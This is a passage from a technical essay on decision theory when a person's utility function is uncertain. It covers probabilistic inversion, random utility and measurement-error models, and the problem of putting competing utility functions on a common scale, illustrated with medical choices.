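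People who reject Independence can reply that the coin is a reasonable hedge, and that a person can decide to accept the first toss. Sticking to that decision may be hard, but it isn't incoherent. People with gaps in their preferences need similar resolve. A patient who may choose freely between unranked options could give up an operation with an 80% chance of success to live with H, then exchange that for an operation with a 75% chance. Each exchange is permissible on its own, but the patient ends up with an option that is worse than the first operation under every utility function. The patient could avoid this loss by remembering the first choice and refusing to undo it on worse terms.

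The case for caution also depends on why the person has several utility functions. If one of them is true but unknown, the person can lose by acting on another, so a guarantee against large losses has some value. If the person's preferences are unsettled, neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ is the true function, and it is unclear what "worst case" means. Levi's rule suits that situation better because it permits both A and B and leaves the person to decide between them.

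Some rules combine a density with caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one for uncertain probabilities that can be adapted to utilities:

$$\text{value of } A=\rho\,EEU(A)+(1-\rho)\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}EU_u(A)$$

Here $\rho$ is the person's confidence in the density, from 0 to 1. In the three-act example, this rule picks A if $\rho$ is above 0.78 and B if it is lower. The rule uses what the person knows about likelihood and still gives weight to the worst case, but it requires both a density and a value for $\rho$. A far-fetched utility function can still change the result through the second term, though its influence shrinks as $\rho$ grows.

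## The view that the distribution describes a population or noisy answers

Densities, sets and cautious rules all deal with uncertainty about what one person wants. A distribution over utilities can also describe a group in which nobody is uncertain. If half of a clinic's patients value H at 0.9, the other half value it at 0.5, and each patient is certain of their own value, then the probability of one half that the distribution gives each value is the share of the clinic's patients who hold it.

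Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, argue that analysts should look for this distribution. They see no mechanism that changes utilities the way evidence changes a rational person's probabilities. Two doctors who disagree about how often an operation succeeds will come closer as they see more results, but two patients who disagree about how bad H is can study the same results and still disagree. Neslo and Cooke therefore call the search for one utility function for a whole group "a fool's errand", and instead try to find how utility functions vary among stakeholders, the people with an interest in the decision.

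They also complain that hardly anyone tests utility models on data that was not used to fit them. A distribution over a population can be tested this way because it implies what share of people will make each choice.

### Working backwards from people's answers

An analyst who knew everyone's utility function could calculate the share of people who would give each answer to a question. Neslo and Cooke go the other way, from the shares to the utility functions, by a technique called probabilistic inversion. They draw a large sample of utility functions from a broad starting distribution and treat each one as a virtual person. All the virtual people start with equal weight. The program works out how each would answer a question, then changes their weights to match the real answers:

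$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\times\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the share of real people who gave answer $a$, and $P(a)$ is the current share of the virtual population that gives it. Adjusting the weights to match the answers to one question usually worsens the match on another, so the program goes through the questions repeatedly until the weights converge.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Six virtual people, one for each possible ranking, are enough to show the method. The table gives their weights as percentages.

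| Ranking, best first | Start | After matching A against B | After matching B against C | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 16.7 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 35.8 |
| A, C, B | 16.7 | 23.3 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| C, A, B | 16.7 | 23.3 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| B, A, C | 16.7 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| B, C, A | 16.7 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| C, B, A | 16.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 |

After the second adjustment, only 65.2% of the virtual population prefers A to B, so the program corrects that share again. The final weights reproduce both observed shares. They also predict that 65% of people will prefer A to C, a comparison nobody has been asked to make.

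That prediction depends heavily on the starting weights. A population in which 30% rank the options A, B, C, 40% rank them C, A, B and 30% rank them B, C, A gives the same answers to the two questions, yet only 30% of it prefers A to C. Everyone prefers A to C in another population that fits those answers. The method picks the distribution that adds the least information to the starting one, so an analyst who starts from different weights may get a different prediction.

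Rankings also give little information about how strongly people feel. If everyone ranks full health above H and H above death, a flat starting distribution for the utility of H stays flat, with a mean of 0.5, even if they would all value H at 0.9 in a standard gamble. An analyst who wants to advise on risky treatments needs answers to questions about gambles, or a model that links the utilities of different outcomes.

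Sometimes no weights fit the answers. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 240%. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so in any population of consistent people the shares could add up to at most 200%. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter turned this argument into a general test, the Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference. For any list of choices, the observed shares must not add up to more than the largest number of those choices that one ranking could produce. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives a one-paragraph proof that, with finitely many options, some distribution over rankings fits the data if and only if the data pass this test. For data that fail, Neslo and Cooke use a variant of their program that averages the adjustments for the different questions and always converges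 on a compromise.

### Nineteen people and seventeen health states

Neslo and Cooke applied the method to a health classification with six criteria: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, anxiety or depression, and cognitive functioning. Each criterion has three levels, which makes 729 health states and 265,356 possible pairs. They selected 17 states and asked 19 people to rank them in five groups of five. The last two states in each group were also the first two in the next.

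They assumed that person $s$ gives health state $i$ the utility

$$u_s(i)=\sum_{j=1}^{6}\omega_{s,j}\,c_{i,j}$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is the state's score on criterion $j$ and $\omega_{s,j}$ is the weight that the person gives to that criterion. Each person's weights are positive and add up to one. Neslo and Cooke prefer to infer the weights from rankings, because people choose between treatments and the health states they lead to, never between criteria. A person also can't say how much mobility matters to them without knowing what "usual activities" covers.

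Six of the 19 people reversed at least one preference when a pair of states came up again. Occasional mistakes could explain this even if their preferences were settled. Each person ranked four pairs twice, and if everyone had a settled order but got 5% of these comparisons wrong at random, about six people in 19 would reverse at least one. The model explained 90% of the variation in the ranking shares for all 19 people and 96% for the 13 who reversed none.

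Pain had the highest average weight, followed by cognitive functioning. But when Neslo and Cooke fitted the groups of states separately, self-care was the most important criterion. People who gave self-care a high weight tended to give cognitive functioning a low one, with a correlation of −0.56. Some of this negative correlation is automatic, since six weights that add up to one and have equal variances must have an average correlation of −0.2.

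A model without criteria, in which each health state could have any utility, fitted almost perfectly. This was bound to happen because anyone who ranks the repeated pairs consistently has some utility function that reproduces all their rankings. A population made up of the 13 people's utility functions would therefore fit exactly.

The out-of-sample check was harder to pass. Neslo and Cooke fitted the model to the ranks that more than 30% of people had given to a state, then predicted the shares for the other ranks. There were only 13 people, so each of those smaller shares represents at most three of them. The individual predictions were inaccurate, and Neslo and Cooke call the validation "not overwhelming". The predictions were about right on average, but the shares for each state must add up to 100%, so some of that agreement is automatic too. The model without criteria predicted better,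 which suggests that the weighted sum leaves something out. A stronger test would be to predict the rankings of people whose answers the analyst had not used at all. *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses* (Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues, 2010) applies the same approach to experts' rankings of diseases that pass from animals to people, with similar checks on consistency and fit.

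### Random utility models

Probabilistic inversion is one way to fit a random utility model, in which the probability of choosing option $i$ from a menu $S$ is the probability that it has the highest utility there:

$$P(i\mid S)=\Pr\big(U_i\ge U_j\ \text{for every } j\in S\big)$$

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that utilities have a normal distribution and estimated it from pairwise comparisons. Economists in the 1950s used probabilities to allow for unstable consumer behaviour, as Lenfant (2018) recounts in *Probabilizing the consumer*. Morris DeGroot, who later helped develop adaptive utility, examined such models with Gordon Becker and Jacob Marschak in *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior* (1963).

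The version that became standard in the 1980s is the logit model, which McFadden derived from random utility in 1974. Each option has an average utility $v_i$, and every choice adds an independent random amount to it. If those amounts follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the probabilities have a simple form:

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{v_j}}$$

The formula treats all options as equally different from one another. Suppose half of patients choose surgery and half choose to live with H, and then a second hospital offers the same operation. The logit model predicts that a third of patients will choose each option, although nobody who preferred H has a reason to switch. McFadden and Kenneth Train later removed this restriction by letting the coefficients in $v_i$ vary across people.

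For gambles, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, worked out which patterns of choice can come from a probability distribution over von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. They found four conditions:

- The choice probabilities change continuously as the available lotteries are mixed with one another.
- Adding a lottery to the menu never makes another lottery more likely to be chosen.
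- Nobody chooses a lottery that is only a mixture of others on the menu.
- Mixing every lottery on the menu with the same further lottery leaves the choice probabilities as they were.

The last condition is Independence, applied to shares of people instead of one person's preferences. Kahneman and Tversky found a certainty effect that violates it. Cyert and DeGroot trace the idea of a random utility function to choices, like those in the Allais paradox, that no fixed utility function can explain. Redrawing the utility function before each choice produces inconsistent choices, but it should produce as many reversals in one direction as in the other, so it can't explain a lopsided pattern like the certainty effect.

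### People who differ and people who waver

The same choice shares can come from very different populations. Suppose half of a clinic's patients choose surgery with a 75% chance of success. Half of them may always value H at 0.5 and the other half at 0.9, or every patient may value H at 0.5 on bad days and 0.9 on good days, which are equally common. Asking each patient once would give the same result in either case.

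The best advice differs between the two clinics. In the clinic with stable patients, learning a patient's utility for H is worth 0.075, as before. In the other clinic, suppose that the utility of living with H is its average over good and bad days. That average is 0.7 for every patient, so all of them should have surgery, and asking them has no value. A doctor who follows each patient's answer on the day will leave half of them with H and lower the average utility from 0.75 to 0.725.

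A third possibility is that patients have stable preferences but make mistakes in reporting them. The same equations can describe all three cases. Eliashberg and Hauser (1985), in *A Measurement Error Approach for Modeling Consumer Risk Preference*, interpret their distribution as measurement uncertainty or as variation across time and situations. They note that, with suitable changes, it could also describe variation across consumers.

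### A model of errors in risk preference

At the time, market researchers who used expected utility typically asked only as many questions as their curve had unknown parameters, so every curve fitted perfectly and the researchers could not see any error. Eliashberg and Hauser ask more questions and treat the disagreement between the answers as information.

In their main example, a new heating system could save a household between $200 and $1,200 a year. The household's utility for a saving of $x$ dollars is

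$$u(x,r)=\Big(\frac{x-200}{1000}\Big)^{r}$$

where a value of $r$ below 1 means aversion to risk. The interviewer asks what chance $p$ of saving $1,200, with $200 as the alternative, is as good as saving $x$ for certain. The model treats the household as drawing a new value of $r$ for each question, so each answer reveals one draw:

$$r_i=\frac{\log p_i}{\log\big[(x_i-200)/1000\big]}$$

For instance, a household that finds $300 for certain as good as a 30% chance of $1,200 has drawn 0.52. In Eliashberg and Hauser's illustration, nine answers give values of $r$ between 0.46 and 0.56. If the errors are normal, the best estimates of the distribution's mean and variance are simply those of the nine values:

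$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.03.

These figures can be used to predict choices. Suppose oil heating has a 30% chance of saving $1,200, gas heating has a 50% chance of saving $600, and each otherwise saves $200. At the average $r$, gas has a utility of 0.316 and oil 0.3. The household will choose oil only if it draws an $r$ above 0.557, and the probability of that is 0.027. If $r$ instead follows an exponential distribution with the same mean, the probability is 0.33. The shape of the distribution can therefore matter as much as its mean, and Eliashberg and Hauser suggest plotting the values of $r$ before choosing a shape. Their nine values fit the normal distribution better.

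The prediction also depends on whether the household draws $r$ once for each choice or once for each option. Write an option's best saving as $x_j$, its chance as $q_j$, and $k_j=-\log[(x_j-200)/1000]$. With normal errors and a separate draw for each option, the probability of choosing option 1 is

$$P_1=\Phi\left(\frac{\hat\mu(k_2-k_1)-\log(q_2/q_1)}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{k_1^2+k_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a single draw, the denominator is $\hat\sigma(k_2-k_1)$ when option 1 has the larger prize. The two versions agree for oil and gas, because the utility of $1,200 is 1 whatever the draw.

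Drawing one utility curve for the whole choice and drawing one for each option lead to very different predictions when the options are nearly alike. Suppose two systems each have a 50% chance of a saving, $610 with one and $600 with the other. A household that draws once always chooses the $610. A household that draws separately for each option chooses the $600 about 37% of the time, because it may judge the two sums by different utility curves. The single draw fits Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, since the household uses one expected utility function to compare all the options. Separate draws are more like ordinary inattention, though few people would overlook an extra $10 that often when the options are side by side.

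### How reliable are people's answers?

Laskey and Fischer (1987), in *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, measured errors in an experiment on air pollution policies. The policies differed in their cost to consumers and in how much illness and death the pollution would cause. Participants assigned utilities to outcomes twice, two weeks apart, and their answers were quite stable. Utility functions from one session, which added up a score for each of the three attributes, also predicted the answers from the other session very accurately.

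When participants ranked the outcomes before assigning utilities, their errors became correlated from one answer to the next. A simple model of this is

$$\varepsilon_k=\rho\,\varepsilon_{k-1}+\nu_k$$

in which each error carries over a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one and adds something new, $\nu_k$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, averaging four answers reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent ones. In Laskey and Fischer's experiment, correcting for the correlation made little difference to the accuracy of the predictions.

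Choices between lotteries have been less reliable. Perez, Hollard and colleagues (2019), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion Task?*, studied a test in which people make a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the number of safe choices measures their aversion to risk. Using data from people who took the test twice, they estimated that errors contributed about as much variance as real differences between people. The reliability of the test, which is the fraction of the variance that comes from real differences, is then

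$$R=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac12$$

A researcher who uses the score to predict some other behaviour will therefore find an effect about half its true size.

Errors like these also make people seem to differ more than they do. Suppose patients' utilities for H are normally distributed with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, and answers have a reliability of one half. The recorded answers will then have a standard deviation of 0.14. A doctor who treats them as exact will value learning a patient's utility at 0.035, when perfect information is worth only 0.020 and one answer of this quality is worth 0.010. *Estimating a Cardinal Attribute from Ordered Categorical Responses Subject to Noise* (1996) avoids this mistake for survey questions about gambles on lifetime income by treating a person's risk tolerance as a hidden quantity that each answer measures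 with error.

### Answers that depend on the question

Averaging removes random error but not a bias that the method of asking produces every time. A recorded utility is better described as

$$\text{answer}=u+m+\varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the shift due to the method. Valuations of health states are 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration than with the ping-pong method, according to *Time trade-off*, a review of questions that ask how many years of life a person would give up for better health. A patient who values H at 0.65 under the ping-pong method might value it at 0.75 or 0.80 under titration. Surgery would be better on the first figure, but not on the others. The review also notes that the number of questions in titration depends on the answers, so people may answer strategically to finish sooner. Starting points influence the answers as well.

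Rating scales and standard gambles give different numbers partly because they measure different things. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of two operations for cancer of the gullet, used both methods with the same patients. It notes that researchers often do not count rating-scale scores as utilities, because the patient takes no risk. Someone can consistently mark H at 60 out of 100 and refuse any gamble with less than an 80% chance of full health, perhaps because they dislike risking death. The gamble answer is more relevant to advice about surgery.

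Other effects are harder to excuse. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), examine influences that make it difficult to speak of "the" utility function of a person. Eliashberg and Hauser cite that paper's finding that answers may depend on whether a question involves only losses or both gains and losses, and on whether it is abstract or concrete. McFadden and colleagues (2005) write that people often answer difficult survey questions with a best guess based on a rule of thumb.

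Such findings support the view that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them. A patient who has never thought about trading years of life against pain may form a preference only during the interview, in which case a different interview would have produced a different preference. More questions of the same kind would then make the answer more precise without bringing it closer to any preference the patient already had. The stability of answers over two weeks in Laskey and Fischer's experiment is only limited evidence against this view, because people who construct an answer the same way both times will give the same answer.

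The argument is weaker when the effects are small compared with the differences that matter to the decision. A shift of 0.15 would not hide the difference between a patient who values H at 0.95 and one who values it at 0.4, and both would get the right advice about surgery under either method of questioning. For a patient near 0.75, the doctor could use both methods and widen the density to cover the disagreement between them. For surveys, McFadden and colleagues similarly recommend building a model of how people answer into the statistical analysis.

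### Using a population to form beliefs about one person

Even if a distribution describes a population, an adviser can use it to form beliefs about one member, as Chajewska and Koller do with their prior. Similarly, a doctor can reasonably use the share of people who are allergic to penicillin as the starting probability that a patient with no known history is allergic. Each patient is either allergic or not, and a test changes only the doctor's belief about it.

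Neslo and Cooke's point about observation doesn't rule this out. They are right that seeing the same evidence gives two patients no reason to want the same things. But two doctors who start with different beliefs about one patient's utility for H should come to agree as the patient answers more questions, just as they would about the success rate of an operation. The doctors are learning a fact about the patient, and Cyert and DeGroot would say the patient can learn it too.

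*Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013) applies probabilistic inversion to a case of this kind. Experts rank possible targets by how attractive they would be to an adversary, and the analyst uses the rankings to derive a distribution over the weights that the adversary gives to the targets' features. The calculation uses Neslo and Cooke's method, but because the experts are judging someone else's preferences, the distribution represents their uncertainty and disagreement about the adversary's utilities.

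The population view still has an advantage when the decision concerns many people. A health service choosing which treatments to fund can use the distribution to estimate how many patients would want each one, and can check the estimate later. A doctor who thinks there is a 50% probability that one patient values H at 0.9 can check such judgements only across many patients.

### Telling difference, wavering and error apart

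Asking each person once cannot distinguish between the three explanations, but asking repeatedly can. Suppose half of all answers favour surgery, and researchers ask each patient twice on one day, changing the wording to reduce the effect of memory, and again a month later. The table shows how often two answers from the same patient should agree under each explanation.

| Explanation | Two answers on the same day | Answers a month apart |
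|---|---|---|
| Patients differ and never waver or make mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Every patient's utility is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 each day | 100% | 50% |
| Patients differ and get 10% of answers wrong | 82% | 82% |

Real data will probably contain a mixture. For numerical answers, a researcher can write the answer that person $j$ gives to question $k$ on day $d$ as

$$y_{jdk}=\mu+b_j+w_{jd}+\varepsilon_{jdk}$$

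Here $b_j$ is the person's lasting difference from the average, $w_{jd}$ is how they feel that day, and $\varepsilon_{jdk}$ is the error in one answer. If these parts are independent, the covariance between a person's answers is the variance of $b$ for answers on different days, and the variance of $b$ plus that of $w$ for answers on the same day. If the total variance is 0.04, the same-day covariance is 0.03 and the covariance across days is 0.02, then half of the variance comes from lasting differences, a quarter from day-to-day wavering and a quarter from error.

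Perez and colleagues' data show how much scores change between two tests, but a single retest cannot show whether a change came from a shift in mood or a slip. Neslo and Cooke's repeated pairs all came from one exercise, so they can reveal mistakes and effects of the surrounding options but not variation from week to week. Using two methods on each test day would also help, because a person who always gives high answers to standard gambles would otherwise appear to have an unusually high utility. If answers drift further apart as the interval between tests grows, the person's tastes may be changing. Wavering from minute to minute would look just like error in all these data. A researcher could show people their conflicting answers and ask whether one was a mistake, though some people might settle the conflict by forming a preference on the spot.

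## Whether different possible utility functions share a scale

Suppose a doctor has questioned a patient repeatedly and is sure that the patient has one of two utility functions, but not which one. To average them, the doctor has to know how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide this conversion rate, because it leaves the unit of each function arbitrary. The main theoretical objection to expected expected utility is that the average depends on this rate, which the person's preferences under each function do not determine.

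### How a change of unit changes the advice

Houlding illustrates the problem with two acts and two equally likely utility functions.

| Act | First function | Second function | Average | Second function tripled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | **2.5** |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | **2** | 0 | 2 |

Act 2 has the higher average at first. Multiplying the second function by 3, or by any other number above 2, gives act 1 the higher average without changing any preference under that function, including preferences among gambles.

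Only the choice of unit causes this problem. Adding 10 to the second function would raise both averages by 5 without changing their order. An analyst therefore needs to compare differences in utility across the functions but can usually ignore their levels. Levels matter when a choice affects the person's later tastes, as when a month of gambling creates a taste for it. Adding a constant to the later function then changes the value of gambling.

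The patient with condition H has the same problem, though the usual scale from 0 to 1 hides it. Averaging favours surgery because its possible gain, 0.25, is larger than its possible loss, 0.15. But if a unit under the function that puts H at 0.9 is worth more than 1.67 units under the other function, the patient should live with H.

The usual scale could easily be wrong, depending on what the patient is unsure about. Suppose the patient knows how bad H is but not how bad it would be to die. Full health is then 0 and H is −1 under both functions, while death is either −10 or −2. These are the same two utility functions as before, since H is either nine tenths of the way or halfway from death to full health. Surgery, with its one-in-four chance of death, is now worth −2.5 or −0.5. The average is −1.5, which is worse than −1 for living with H. If the patient instead knows how bad death is and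 is unsure about H, the usual scale is right and surgery is better. A standard gamble that revealed the true function would give the same number, 0.9 or 0.5, whether the patient had been unsure about death or about H.

### Fixing the best and the worst outcome

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, looks for conditions under which the average produces sensible recommendations. Houlding reports a condition from that work called extremum equivalence, which requires all the possible utility functions to agree on the best and worst outcomes and to assign them the same values, usually 1 for the best and 0 for the worst.

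According to Houlding, Boutilier justifies maximising expected expected utility by treating the decision as a compound gamble, in which the first stage selects a utility function and the second is a standard gamble. This generalises the coin toss between two gambles that represented the patient's doubt about H. Under any one function $u$, replacing every outcome by its equivalent standard gamble turns an act $A$ into a gamble between two outcomes, in which the best outcome has probability $EU_u(A)$. Averaging this probability over the functions gives the overall probability of the best outcome, which equals $EEU(A)$. Anyone who accepts the standard conditions should therefore choose the act with the highest expected expected utility.

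The averaging step adds up chances of full health under different tastes as if a chance under one were worth the same as a chance under another. We can test this with two imaginary tickets, supposing that H is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.5 to the patient. The first ticket gives the patient full health if H is worth 0.9 and death if it is worth 0.5, and the second does the reverse. A patient who meets Boutilier's condition is indifferent between the tickets. But if full health is worth 0 under both utility functions, and death is worth −10 when H is worth 0.9 and −2 when H is worth 0.5, the first ticket is worth −1 on average and the second −5. Both functions rank full health best and death worst, so agreement about the extremes is not enough. The argument also assumes that the gap between them is equally large under both functions.

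Analysts routinely make that assumption. Chajewska and Koller used the same two endpoints for every woman in their prenatal data. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) gives the lowest sum of money a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. Fixing the endpoints this way is harmless when an analyst evaluates acts under a single function, which needs some zero and unit. It becomes a substantive assumption when the analyst averages several candidates or takes the lowest expected utility among them, but the unanimity rule does not need it.

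Houlding considers extremum equivalence unreasonable for many decisions. A shopper may prefer apples in one state of mind and bananas in another, so neither fruit is best in both. An analyst can sometimes solve this problem by bringing in other outcomes. Houlding suggests describing one state of mind as that in which the shopper finds bananas as nice as their favourite food, and the other as that in which they find bananas as bad as their least favourite. If the shopper knows both of those foods well, and the difference between them matters equally in both states, the two foods can serve as the fixed points.

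Houlding also objects that the strength of a preference involving some third outcome might vary even when the extremes are agreed. That variation alone is not a problem, because Boutilier's condition allows H to be worth 0.9 or 0.5. The problem is that the stakes as a whole may vary, as they do for the patient who is unsure how bad death is.

### Comparing outcomes across tastes

Houlding's own solution is to ask the person directly for the missing comparisons. The person compares pairs, each made up of an outcome and the state of mind in which they receive it. The best pair gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and a standard gamble between those two measures the utility of any other pair.

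Utility functions on such a scale are commensurable, meaning that the person's hypothetical choices match the numbers across states of mind as well as within them. If three pairs have utilities $v_1 > v_2 > v_3$, the second should be as good as a gamble that yields the first with probability

$$p=\frac{v_2-v_3}{v_1-v_3}$$

and the third otherwise. (Houlding's formal definition gives the probability as $v_2/v_1$, which is correct only when $v_3$ is 0.)

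Houlding admits that asking about every pair would defeat the purpose, because the person would have to know their preferences over even more items than in the standard theory. But if the analyst already knows each utility function except for its zero and unit, the person only has to place each function's highest and lowest values on the common scale.

Houlding works through a medical example. A patient has to choose among treatments that differ in side effects, $s$, and speed of recovery, $t$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In one state of mind, a fast recovery is what matters most, and in the other it is only fairly important. The utility functions, before scaling, are

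$$u_1=t, \qquad u_2=0.5s+0.5t$$

The patient judges that the best pair is perfect scores on both counts in the first state of mind, and that the worst is zero on both counts in that same state. The first function therefore already runs from 0 to 1 and needs no change. In the second state of mind, the patient finds perfect scores as good as a 0.7 chance of the best pair, and zero scores as good as a 0.2 chance. If the rescaled function is $a u_2+b$, these two answers require

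$$a+b=0.7, \qquad b=0.2$$

so $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.2. The thesis prints 0.4 and 0.3, which put the top in the right place but the bottom at 0.3. The correct function is

$$\tilde{u}_2=0.25s+0.25t+0.2$$

Suppose a fast, harsh treatment scores 0.1 for side effects and 0.8 for speed, while a slow, gentle one scores 0.9 and 0.4. The fast treatment is better by 0.4 under the first function. The gentle one is better under the second, by 0.2 before scaling and 0.1 after. Without scaling, the patient should choose the fast treatment only if the first state of mind has a probability above one third. With scaling, a probability above one fifth is enough. The two calculations therefore favor different treatments for a patient who puts the probability at 25%. The misprinted figures lower the threshold to one sixth, so using them would lead to the wrong choice only if the patient's probability fell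 between one sixth and one fifth.

The value of $b$ does not affect the comparison between the treatments, because it adds the same amount to both. The comparison depends on the distance of 0.5 between the top and the bottom of the second function. The patient could therefore skip the two separate placements and judge only how much is at stake in one state of mind compared with the other.

Even Houlding doesn't always ask for these judgements. In a second example, about money, three logarithmic curves represent different degrees of risk aversion. Houlding puts them on a common scale by assuming extremum equivalence, so $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1 on every curve.

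### Can people compare tastes that they cannot choose?

Nobody could offer the patient one of Houlding's gambles, since people cannot choose which tastes they truly have. If utilities only summarise choices, these comparisons have no meaning, because no possible choice would reveal them.

Houlding replies that the standard theory already relies on hypothetical choices. Completeness requires a preference between any two gambles, including many that nobody will ever face, and the drug in a standard gamble is imaginary. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to questions just because they are hypothetical. But the drug could exist, and a patient who had answered carelessly would then regret it. An answer about having different true tastes cannot be tested this way, even in principle.

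It is also unclear which standpoint the patient should answer from. A patient who cares most about speed may think a slow recovery would be dreadful for someone with that priority, while a patient who doesn't may think it would be a passing frustration. Houlding considers whether preferences over the scaled utilities could depend on the person's actual state of mind, and rules this out on the ground that the utilities are already comparable, which is what the gambles were supposed to establish.

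A better defence starts from comparisons that people make without choosing. Two people's utility functions give no meaning to the statement that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Yet, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) observe in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, we often seem able to compare how strongly people want things. The patient can make a similar comparison by imagining a slow recovery in each state of mind and remembering times when waiting was unbearable or merely dull. The resulting ratio will be rough, and it counts as evidence only if utility may draw on something besides preference, which strict readers of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem will deny.

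### What choices can reveal

Choices do provide some information about the scale, because people can make arrangements whose results depend on their tastes, such as paying to keep two trips open. But as in Dekel and colleagues' work on menus, the payment doesn't show whether a person has a small chance of a strong taste or a larger chance of a mild one.

Economists know this difficulty from state-dependent utility. Money, for example, may be worth more or less to someone who falls ill, which complicates the choice of health insurance. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, set out the problem for an act that gives outcome $f(s_j)$ in state $s_j$. A person with probabilities $p_j$ and utility functions $U_j$ values the act at

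$$\sum_j p_j\,U_j\big(f(s_j)\big)$$

Another person may have different probabilities $q_j$ and different utility functions $W_j$. If $p_jU_j=q_jW_j$ in every state, the two people will always make the same choices. What people choose depends only on the product of probability and utility, so observing their choices cannot separate probability from utility.

With tastes in place of states, let $k_u$ be the size of the unit under utility function $u$. The person then ranks acts by

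$$\sum_u P(u)\,k_u\,EU_u(A)$$

and each function has a weight of $P(u)\,k_u$. In Houlding's two-act case, tripling the second function at equal chances has exactly the same effect as keeping its original unit and raising its probability to 0.75.

A doctor can therefore use a patient's answer in an interview without knowing which beliefs produced it. The patient who thinks death is equally likely to be −10 or −2 would be indifferent between H and the experimental drug if the drug had a 0.83 chance of a cure, because an average loss of 6 from dying, multiplied by a one-in-six chance of death, equals the loss of 1 from H. A patient who thought the stakes were equal, and was five-sixths sure that H was worth 0.9, would give the same answer. In either case, 0.83 is the right figure to compare with the operation's 0.75, and the patient should live with H.

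The scale matters more when the adviser does the averaging. A doctor who learns from a database that half of similar patients value H at 0.9 and half at 0.5 will calculate a mean of 0.7 and recommend surgery. The doctor gets the probabilities from the database but assumes that the two values are in the same units. If a client has thought about their own uncertainty, their answer already reflects both the probabilities and the units, apart from reporting errors.

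New evidence doesn't separate probability from scale either. Bayes' rule multiplies each function's probability by the likelihood of the evidence, which multiplies its weight (probability times scale) by the same factor. An analyst can therefore update the weights without knowing the probabilities and scales separately, much as Wakker and Zank show that a person can revise preferences in light of new information without having prior probabilities. The weights also determine how questions rank in value, so an analyst can use them to choose which question to ask. But predicting how often people will turn out to like bananas requires the probabilities themselves.

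Most of the papers that Wakker and Zank review recover probabilities by using information from outside ordinary choice. In some, people choose as if an experimenter had set the probabilities of the states. Others use lotteries over outcomes that belong to different states, which is Houlding's method applied to states of the world. Others assume that certain outcomes are worth the same in every state, as Boutilier does for the best and the worst. Another approach relies on people being able to influence which state occurs, but a person who cannot change their true tastes has no such influence.

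### Setting the scale by a formula

If neither choices nor introspection can fix the units, an analyst might set them by a rule. Philosophers have studied such rules most closely for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, since each theory may have its own units for the value of actions. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider rules that equalize some statistic, such as the range or variance, across the functions.

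The rules can disagree even in a small case. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely, and there are five options:

| Option | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second function | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only A and B are serious candidates. A is better by 9 units under the first function and B is better by 10 units under the second, so A is the better choice if one unit of the first function counts for more than 1.11 units of the second.

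| What the rule makes equal | First function | Second function | Weight of a unit under the first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | B |
| Best minus mean | 7.8 | 6 | 0.77 | B |
| Mean minus worst | 2.2 | 4 | 1.82 | A |
| Standard deviation (equal variance) | 3.92 | 4.90 | 1.25 | A |
| Average gap between two options | 4.2 | 6 | 1.43 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 2.2 | 4 | 1.82 | A |

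Equal range is extremum equivalence without the requirement that the functions agree on which outcomes are best and worst. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each objected that it is arbitrary, since one could equally well equalise distances from the mean. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour equal variance, because they think it does most to give every theory or person an "equal say". They formalise "equal say" in two ways. Equal variance follows from reasonable-looking conditions under both, while each of its rivals satisfies at most one of the two formalisations.

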